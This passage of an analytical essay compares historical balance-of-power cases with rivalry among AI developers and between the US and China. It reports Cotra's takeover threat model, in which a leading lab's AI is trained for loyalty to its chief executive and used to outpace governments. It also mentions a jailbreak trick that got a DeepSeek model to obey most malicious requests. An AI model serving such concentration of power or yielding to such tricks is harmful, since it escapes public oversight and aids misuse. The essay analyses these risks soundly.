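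In 1984 Reagan warned Zia not to enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent, far below the level a bomb requires. Pakistan exceeded the limit, and the aid continued. In 1985 Congress required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so through 1989, despite growing evidence that Pakistan was close to having one. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped.

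The timing fits the dependence explanation at least as well as Resnick's. Washington enforced its rule once it no longer needed Pakistan, and by then the programme had nearly succeeded. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a network run by one of its leading scientists, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Pakistan's nuclear programme began in the 1970s and relied on stolen European designs and Chinese help, so American aid did not create it. Carter's sanctions had not stopped it, and a tougher policy from Reagan might also have failed. But the alliance gave Zia money and protection from sanctions while Pakistan learned to build a bomb, and later sanctions could not remove that knowledge. Pakistan did serve as the counterweight Washington wanted. The Afghan resistance it supplied inflicted heavy losses on the Soviet occupiers and contributed to their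 withdrawal.

### Iraq from 1982 to 1988

Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, and by the summer of 1982 Iran had driven his army back and entered Iraq. The Reagan administration feared an Iranian victory. It removed Iraq from the American list of states that sponsor terrorism, guaranteed credit for Iraqi purchases of American food, and gave Saddam intelligence about Iranian forces. The United States and Iraq restored diplomatic relations in 1984.

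By then Iraq was using chemical weapons. The State Department condemned this publicly in March 1984, but cooperation with Iraq grew. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. The Senate voted for sanctions that September, after the fighting with Iran had ended, but the administration opposed them and they never became law.

Dependence explains this case less well than it explains Pakistan. In 1982 Iraq was losing and badly needed help, so Washington should have been able to set conditions. Resnick concludes that his theory explains the result better than the two rival theories. A defender of the policy could answer that a threat to abandon Iraq was not credible while the administration thought an Iranian victory would be worse, but that defense no longer applied once the war was over.

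Saddam's Arab neighbours took a larger risk. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the smaller Gulf monarchies feared both Iran's revolution and Iraq's claims to Gulf territory. According to Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, these states financed Saddam's war and let him use their territory for attacks on Iran. They also hedged by forming the Gulf Cooperation Council, an alliance among themselves, and by moving closer to the United States. In August 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, which had lent him billions of dollars. An American-led coalition drove him out the following year. The Gulf states had strengthened a man they could not restrain, but they could still turn to the United States for protection.

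Iraq got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and France, so Washington was far from solely responsible for Saddam's strength. Iran did fail to defeat him, but Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds suffered the worst effects of Washington's policy, and neither group had a say in it.

### Whether rivals make better allies than friends

Members of an alliance often free ride, leaving the others to supply the resources for fighting. Niou and Zeigler use a mathematical model to argue that distrust between allies can reduce free riding. In the model, three players have resources that add up to 1, and each divides its share between production and fighting. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the resources put into fighting, and the winners take what the losers have left.

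Suppose two players ally against a third that holds a share *w* of all resources, and the allies do not fear each other. In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing only their own spending, the allies together spend (1 + *w*)²/9 on fighting and the third player spends (1 + *w*)(2 − *w*)/9. The allies' chance of winning is (1 + *w*)/3. If all three players start with equal resources, *w* is one third, and the allies win only four times in nine although they hold two thirds of the resources. Each ally spends about 30 per cent of its resources on fighting, while their enemy spends about 74 per cent.

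Niou and Zeigler then add the possibility that the allies will turn on each other. This gives each a second reason to arm, so both contribute more and the alliance becomes more likely to win. The weaker ally contributes a larger share of its resources than the stronger one. In general, the model favours joining a stronger side made up of friends, and balancing against a stronger side alongside enemies.

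This argument for hostile partners is ingenious, but it assumes that whatever an ally spends out of fear of its partner also helps against the common enemy. One of the paper's examples suggests otherwise. Mao and Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, joined forces against Japan, but Chiang kept several hundred thousand soldiers watching the communist areas. The two sides resumed their civil war after Japan's defeat.

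Niou and Zeigler also cite a count of 135 militarised conflicts between allied states from 1816 to 2001. Such conflicts are therefore not rare, but estimating the risk for any one alliance would also require knowing how many alliances there were and how long they lasted.

### Coalitions against leading powers on land and at sea

*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that Europe's great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that.

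Sea powers met much less resistance than land powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared how states formed coalitions within Europe and in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. At sea, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller balancing coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. Although a navy can ruin a rival's trade, it cannot occupy the rival's capital by itself.

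The result supports Walt's view that states respond to threat as well as strength, and it helps explain why Western Europe joined the United States after 1945. But Levy and Thompson studied only how great powers behaved, and Britain could seem harmless to other great powers while it was conquering India. Their count of coalitions also leaves out states that armed themselves without allies, as Germany did when it built a battle fleet against Britain before 1914.

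### Evidence from outside modern Europe

Waltz wrote that "hegemony leads to balance" and that it had done so through all the centuries we can contemplate. Almost all the evidence for this came from modern Europe, whose history had inspired the theory. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked for evidence elsewhere. A book by the same group, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the research in detail and presents eight case studies, including the Assyrian empire, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

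They counted an action as balancing only if a state took it to check a potential hegemon. A state that sided with the potential hegemon against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning, however much it feared that enemy. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and classed a system as mainly hierarchical if one power dominated most of it. Rome therefore counts as a hegemon even though it never ruled Parthia or most of the Germans.

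Kaufman and colleagues found that their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". States might have tried to balance and failed, so the researchers also looked for alliances, military build-ups and attempts to copy the leading power's methods. Balance-of-power theory could be right about how states react to a potential hegemon and still be wrong about the usual result. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject, a political scientist reaches a similar view. He thinks the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence, and that a weak version can survive only by separating Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about outcomes.

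### Why balancing fails

When some states stop a conqueror, the others are safer too, even if they did nothing. Each state therefore has a reason to leave the effort to others. Distant states can leave the fighting to the conqueror's neighbours, who may decide that submitting on mild terms is better than being destroyed. In China during the third century BCE, the state of Zhao was fighting Qin, the strongest of the warring kingdoms, and asked its neighbour Qi for grain. According to traditional histories, Qi refused. Qin won, and by 221 BCE it had conquered Zhao, Qi and all the other kingdoms.

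An ambitious power can encourage such behaviour by offering land or peace to one opponent at a time, as Hitler did with Stalin in 1939. Kaufman and colleagues note that these divide-and-conquer tactics are likely to work best when one state is already stronger than the rest, which is also when balancing is most necessary. Ideological hostility makes opponents easier to divide. It also makes waiting more attractive, since a government may hope that two regimes it hates will exhaust each other.

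States may also recognise the danger too late, or oppose the wrong power. When several states seek hegemony at once, a coalition against one can help another. Around 201 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Philip was nearer and looked more dangerous, which fits Walt's theory, but Rome defeated him, came to dominate Greece within about fifty years, and ended Greek independence. Similarly, Babylon joined other enemies of Assyria in destroying its empire in the late seventh century BCE, then took over much of its territory.

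Conquest can also provide the resources for more conquest. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whose theory Kaufman and colleagues use, argued that the benefits of expansion at first exceed its costs. In agricultural societies, more land meant more food, taxes and soldiers. A larger state could spread the cost of defence over more people and no longer paid tolls on trade within its borders. Better transport made distant provinces easier to hold. A conqueror whom a coalition might have stopped early could, twenty years later, control the resources of several of its former members.

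Modern Europe escaped domination by a single power partly because new powers kept entering from its edges. The historian Ludwig Dehio pointed to Russia and the United States, whose strength came largely from outside the area that a conqueror such as Napoleon or Hitler controlled. Strong local identities can also make conquered territory hard to hold. If these were the main reasons, Europe avoided domination less through the skill of its diplomats than through its geography and the loyalties of its peoples.

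### Selection effects

The data probably miss some of balancing's greatest successes, because a ruler who expects a coalition to form against him may never try to expand, leaving no war or alliance to count. But a system that falls under one empire may stay under it for centuries, so a single failure can account for much of the historical record.

The choice of cases may also exaggerate how often balancing fails. Assyria, Rome and Qin are well known because they succeeded, while would-be conquerors whose neighbours stopped them early left fewer traces. To address this, Kaufman and colleagues checked their conclusions against a larger database covering most of known international history. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a few famous empires, but it cannot show the wars that fear of a coalition prevented.

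Governments have a particular motive to hide cooperation with a regime their own people detest, so records of formal alliances probably undercount it. These records omit the tacit American partnership with China, for example. Bolsinger notes that international relations theorists have concentrated on acknowledged alliances, although secret ties matter too.

Comparing ideological enemies with ordinary allies is harder still, because governments usually turn to a hated regime when the danger is severe and they have no better partner. Under those conditions, they would probably make more concessions and lose more often even with a friendly partner. Resnick's comparison with Britain only partly solves this problem, because in the early 1950s Britain depended on the United States for its security, while in the 1980s the United States depended on Pakistan for its route into Afghanistan.

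## Rival companies as a check on the leading AI developer: OpenAI and Google, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 a group of entrepreneurs and researchers in California founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, because they did not want Google to be the only developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a leading London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. Unlike Francis I and Churchill, who had to take help from existing powers whose values they rejected, OpenAI's founders tried to create a rival to Google that shared their values, though within two years they were afraid of one another.

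### "Someone other than Google"

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the idea for OpenAI to Elon Musk in May 2015. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. Musk wanted it to announce $1 billion in funding so that it would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook.

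Google was strong in AI. Musk testified in 2026 that it then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). There is much less evidence that Google meant to dominate anyone. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but this was his own description of the company.

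He also described a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. In Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk recalls asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. If Page meant this, the two men's values were as strongly opposed as those of any two rulers in the earlier cases. But Musk was recounting a private conversation while suing over OpenAI's original purpose, and one remark is weak evidence of what Google would have done.

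The founders' theory of how OpenAI would help resembled Madison's. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, explained it in a draft answer for *Wired* in March 2016. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". OpenAI would bring this about by giving its research away.

A correspondent whose name is blacked out had already warned Musk that open publication would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. By July 2017 he was also recommending that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). Exclusive access to a new chip was one way to do this, and would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. Brockman's theory required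 many developers of roughly equal strength, but a company needs much the same computers to catch up with Google as to replace it.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise the billions of dollars they needed, and they began to negotiate over forming a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote at the time that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

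This did not reassure Sutskever and Brockman. On 20 September they told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They acknowledged that he said he did not want such control, but they objected to his being able to take it, for the same reason Pettit objects to a kindly master.

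In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also said they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats this passage as the main revelation. Yet they also praised Altman as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk, so they were relying on Altman, whom they doubted, to restrain Musk.

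Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018, after warning that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while defending itself against Musk, and the selection makes him look domineering. The doubts about Altman are more credible because OpenAI gained nothing by printing them.

Altman became chief executive of a new for-profit arm, which the non-profit's board controlled. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within days and most of the directors left, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recalls. After that, the strongest checks on OpenAI were outside the company.

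### Anthropic, xAI and Musk's lawsuit

People who stopped trusting OpenAI founded two of its main competitors. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues who disagreed with its direction, and started Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk started xAI in March 2023. Both companies built frontier models because their founders did not expect outside criticism to restrain OpenAI. The founders also took on some of the pressures they had objected to. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

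Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of breaking their commitment to remain a non-profit. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. In effect, he was trying to take back his support, including about $38 million in early funding, from a counterweight he no longer trusted.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland found after about two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the deadlines for suing had passed in 2021 and 2022,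 before most of the public had heard of the company.

OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk certainly had a commercial motive, but a rival with selfish motives can still protect the public, as Madison's vain senator can. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from this lawsuit, because each side had a reason to expose the other. Unlike rival states, rival companies are also subject to a court with power over both of them.

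Several cases continue. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that Musk and xAI still accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out competitors, for instance by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding them. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and in July she appointed a mediator. In a separate Texas suit, Musk's companies allege that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A judge dismissed that claim in June, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI has appealed.

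### Whether rivalry prevented domination or sped up the race

OpenAI publicly overtook Google with ChatGPT in November 2022, and since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the strongest publicly available model at some point. This "fierce competition," which weakened Musk's antitrust claims, is roughly what he and Altman said they wanted in 2015.

It is less clear that founding OpenAI was necessary for this. Facebook was already spending heavily on AI, and researchers moved easily between laboratories, so Google might have lost its lead anyway. Still, it was OpenAI that took the lead, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The case that these rivals kept any one developer from getting far ahead is at least as good as the case that the Ottomans restrained Charles V.

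Critics answer that every new rival also made the others hurry. The best-known example is Google, which had held back its own chatbots, partly because it worried about their reliability, but announced Bard within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Brockman had foreseen the danger in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI must not join "a down-to-the-wire race", since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

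It is hard to estimate how much time the world lost, because Google without competitors might have moved slowly for years or might have used its lead to build AGI in private. OpenAI's founders chose to add a competitor to a dangerous field on everyone's behalf, and the benefits and harms fell mostly on people who had no say in that choice. Nobody can now remove the companies or the knowledge that resulted.

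### Cotra's argument that the check may disappear

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues in a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence that even if competition has worked so far, it may stop working when it matters most.

Cotra begins with defence. She says AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. Auditors may also need AI to detect fraud by AI, and armies may need it to face other armies' AI. Society can manage this dependence as long as several companies offer systems of similar ability, because it can use one company's AI to guard against another's. Cotra says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

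Once AI does much of the work of AI research, each month brings more progress, so a lead of a few months becomes a larger lead in capability. The leading company may then have a system against which neither human institutions nor any rival's AI can defend. If that company were Anthropic, people would have to rely on its model, Claude, to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained its system to be loyal to its chief executive, the police and the army would depend on an AI that answered to him. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

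A hypothetical example shows how quickly the gap could grow. Company A is three months ahead of company B. If one unit is the progress a company makes in a month at today's speed, A leads by three units. Once a company's AI reaches a certain level, the company's research speeds up, and it makes 2 units of progress in the first month, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. A reaches that level now, and B reaches it in three months.

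| Months from now | A's position | B's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 126 | 14 | 112 |

B is always exactly three months behind, but the gap grows from 3 units to 112. This result depends heavily on the assumption that research keeps getting faster. If AI instead made research four times as fast and then no faster, the gap would be 12 units when B reached the threshold and would stay there. A shortage of chips or slow experiments could limit the speed of research in this way. B might also narrow the gap somewhat by hiring A's staff or copying its methods. Cotra says that the outcome depends on how fast the takeoff is, and claims only a good chance that a small lead becomes an overwhelming one.

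To turn a far better AI into power, a company would still need factories, energy and people willing to carry out its plans, and a government that noticed in time could send in the police. Cotra's scenario requires the company to move faster than the government can understand what is happening. That seems more plausible if the company keeps its best models to itself.

Cotra thinks the obvious remedy, keeping several companies level with one another, would be hard to achieve, and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make sure its systems stay under human control. She is more interested in two other rules, both of which would need a third party to verify compliance.

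One rule would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. In the example, B could then buy A's model on the day A began to use it. If B used it equally well, both would speed up together and the gap would stay at 3. But a model that can speed up AI research may also help criminals or hostile states, and under this rule a company could not withhold it. A company could also get around the rule by charging more than its rivals can afford, or by keeping most of the computers needed to run the model.

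Her other rule would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to prevent the chief executive from secretly training in a different loyalty. This rule does not depend on having rivals, and it addresses the worry that Sutskever and Brockman expressed in 2017 more directly than another competitor would. However, much would depend on who decides what the law requires.

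### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the American government tested how competitors respond when one of them refuses a powerful customer. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, though he accepted that the military should make operational decisions. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using its technology in their work for the department.

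Anthropic's competitors gave the Pentagon alternatives to Anthropic's models. At the end of February, within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic, Altman announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models for classified work. He said that it preserved limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the switch from Anthropic was nearly complete.

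If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Altman claimed, its agreement may have protected the public as much as Anthropic's refusal did. But it still made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. If every leading company had refused the same uses, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or do without the best models. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court brief, but both companies kept supplying the Pentagon. Competition can therefore restrain a company that abuses its strength, but it can also penalise one that uses its strength to refuse a customer's demands.

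In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. He argues that the companies and the state have not yet reached a stable balance. If he is right about the motive, the other companies had reason to be cautious.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different outcomes largely to the two statutes. The statute in the California case concerns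 risks from an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The Washington majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

That last point shows a limit of Cotra's second rule. A model trained to obey the law would sometimes have to refuse an official who asked for something illegal, and the official might call the refusal a security risk. Her rule would protect the public better against a chief executive than against a government that can punish the developer before a court has decided what the law allows.

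Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

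Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. It nevertheless raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had many private customers, but a smaller company that depended on government contracts might not have survived doing so.

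### Agreeing to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei argued publicly that AI companies needed to pace the development of the most advanced models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk endorsed Amodei's position. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

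The promise to admit evaluators matters more than the general agreement because outsiders can see whether a company keeps it. It also shows competitors restraining one another without catching up, since Anthropic's pledge made it awkward for OpenAI to offer less. Slowing down alone is harder, because a company that pauses loses customers, while its rivals share the safety benefit and may use the time to overtake it. Amodei has also called for regulation that covers every American frontier company, as CNA notes, and this would remove that disadvantage. The Trump administration has preferred a policy of growth.

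An agreement on pace could ease the conflict that Cotra identifies, because companies could take time over safety without falling behind one another. But it would require competitors to decide together how fast to improve their products, which is the kind of arrangement antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies that can coordinate a pause can also coordinate to keep out newcomers, hide accidents or resist regulation. The public would then face a small group acting as one, even though it had accepted the dangers of a race to prevent such a concentration of power.

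Whether the companies remain rivals therefore depends largely on who can inspect the agreement and end it. If a pause had published terms, was enforced by a public authority and could be challenged in court, the companies would still be rivals in most other respects. They would not be under a private agreement among a few chief executives, even if all of them sincerely wanted safety. Neither agreement would bind laboratories in China unless the Chinese government accepted it, and any American company that does not want to slow down can cite those laboratories as a reason not to.

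## China as a counterweight to an American lead in AI

American companies build the strongest AI models, and only Chinese companies are close behind. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If AI becomes powerful enough for one country to impose its will on the others, that country will probably be the United States, and China is the only state that might be able to restrain it.

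People often mix the question of whether Chinese dominance in AI would be worse than American dominance with the question of whether a strong China is better than no counterweight to the United States. Someone can dread Chinese dominance and still want China to stay strong, just as a Venetian in 1530 might have much preferred Charles V to Suleiman as a ruler and still been glad that Suleiman kept Charles busy. Someone else might see little difference between the two governments but hope that one of them wins quickly, because a long contest seems to them more dangerous than either victory.

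### The case for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence. He thought a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He also feared what a dictator could do at home with robot police and soldiers, because coups and revolts succeed when enough people refuse orders, and machines might never refuse them.

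Aschenbrenner trusted experiment, competition and the correction of errors, and did not claim to know that American values are the right ones. A permanent dictatorship would end all three, which is a strong reason to fear Chinese dominance. This argument gives less support to American dominance, because a power that no outsider can resist may also stop correcting its errors.

His other argument was that "a healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two countries racing side by side could not risk the delay.

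Anthropic made a similar case in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two ways the next two years might go. In one, the American government has stopped the smuggling of advanced chips into China, closed off Chinese companies' access to such chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models in this scenario are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, while Chinese AI companies find customers only in a small group of autocracies.

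In the other scenario, the government has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. The Chinese state adopts AI faster than democracies do. Its hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres serve a growing part of the world economy.

Anthropic concentrates on chips because China is short of them. It cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. To show what a Chinese lead might mean, it points to Xinjiang, where the security services already use facial recognition and biometric records against ethnic minorities. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic argues that AI may remove this limit.

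It also argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by an American government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Amodei added a military argument in September 2026. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to risk losing control of AI, which American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects kept control, he thought they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore argued that companies in democracies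 can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

These arguments make a good case that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance, at least for people who now live in democracies, but a much weaker case that American dominance would be better than a balance. Anthropic's introduction warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the detailed version of the bad scenario Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, which is closer to a balance of power than to Chinese rule. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence" and of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its proposals, which would hold back competitors that charge less.

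### What a lead would have to consist of

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI turns into domination. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. A country whose model scores well on tests still has to find the minerals for drones, make the parts, train the engineers and get the finished drones to the battlefield.

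He suggests looking for specific gaps in capability. If Chinese systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, China would have a serious advantage however the two countries ranked overall. One would still have to ask whether the attacks worked outside a laboratory, could be carried out on a large scale, and would still work after the next model release.

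If Bauschard is right, an American lead in models is also less threatening than it looks, and China may already be a counterweight for reasons that have little to do with its models. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, notes that China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. But Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to build robots and factories so fast that existing ones would soon matter little. Bauschard asks in reply why anyone assumes that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

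Estimates of China's position vary with what the writer is arguing for. The Cipher Brief's writer, who wants Washington to stop trying to deny China chips, puts the Chinese lag at only two or three months. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think slowing down would let China win have misread its capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If China is as weak as Vagle suggests, the United States can slow down without letting China win, but China is also less of a counterweight than people may think.

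### Whether American control would be benign

The best reason to prefer American dominance is that American leaders face elections, courts and a free press, which have few equivalents in China. This reason doesn't depend on American officials being better people. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) applies an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that a country develops well only when society is strong enough to counterbalance the state. He finds it hard to identify any such force in Chinese society. Personal freedom has grown there with the private economy, but the authorities control the media and universities and block independent organising. The constitution also rules out any challenge to the Communist Party's monopoly on power.

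These institutions protect Americans far better than they protect anyone else. People in India or Brazil can't vote out an American president, and in Pettit's view a foreign power that could interfere at will is a master even if it is a democracy. An American lead might also weaken the institutions. Aschenbrenner worried about lasting totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

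Amodei has acknowledged this danger. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and proposed new laws or even a constitutional amendment against them, but he considered the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad. His main worry about autonomous weapons was that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance began a month later.

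A strong China can't stop an American government from spying on Americans, and fear of China may make such spying easier to defend. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators who questioned him in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer accepts that some people who make this argument are sincere, but others want government contracts or looser regulation. A foreign counterweight can protect foreigners from American power, but Americans need checks at home, which a contest with China may weaken.

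### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would pose three dangers. The simplest is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win.

The race could also lead to war. Governments under pressure may let machines make more military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of a nuclear launch. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each government could overestimate its own strength, and both could enter a war expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first or try to sabotage the rival's data centres. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Bauschard makes the related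 point that the large lead Amodei wants might make Beijing think it has little time left to act.

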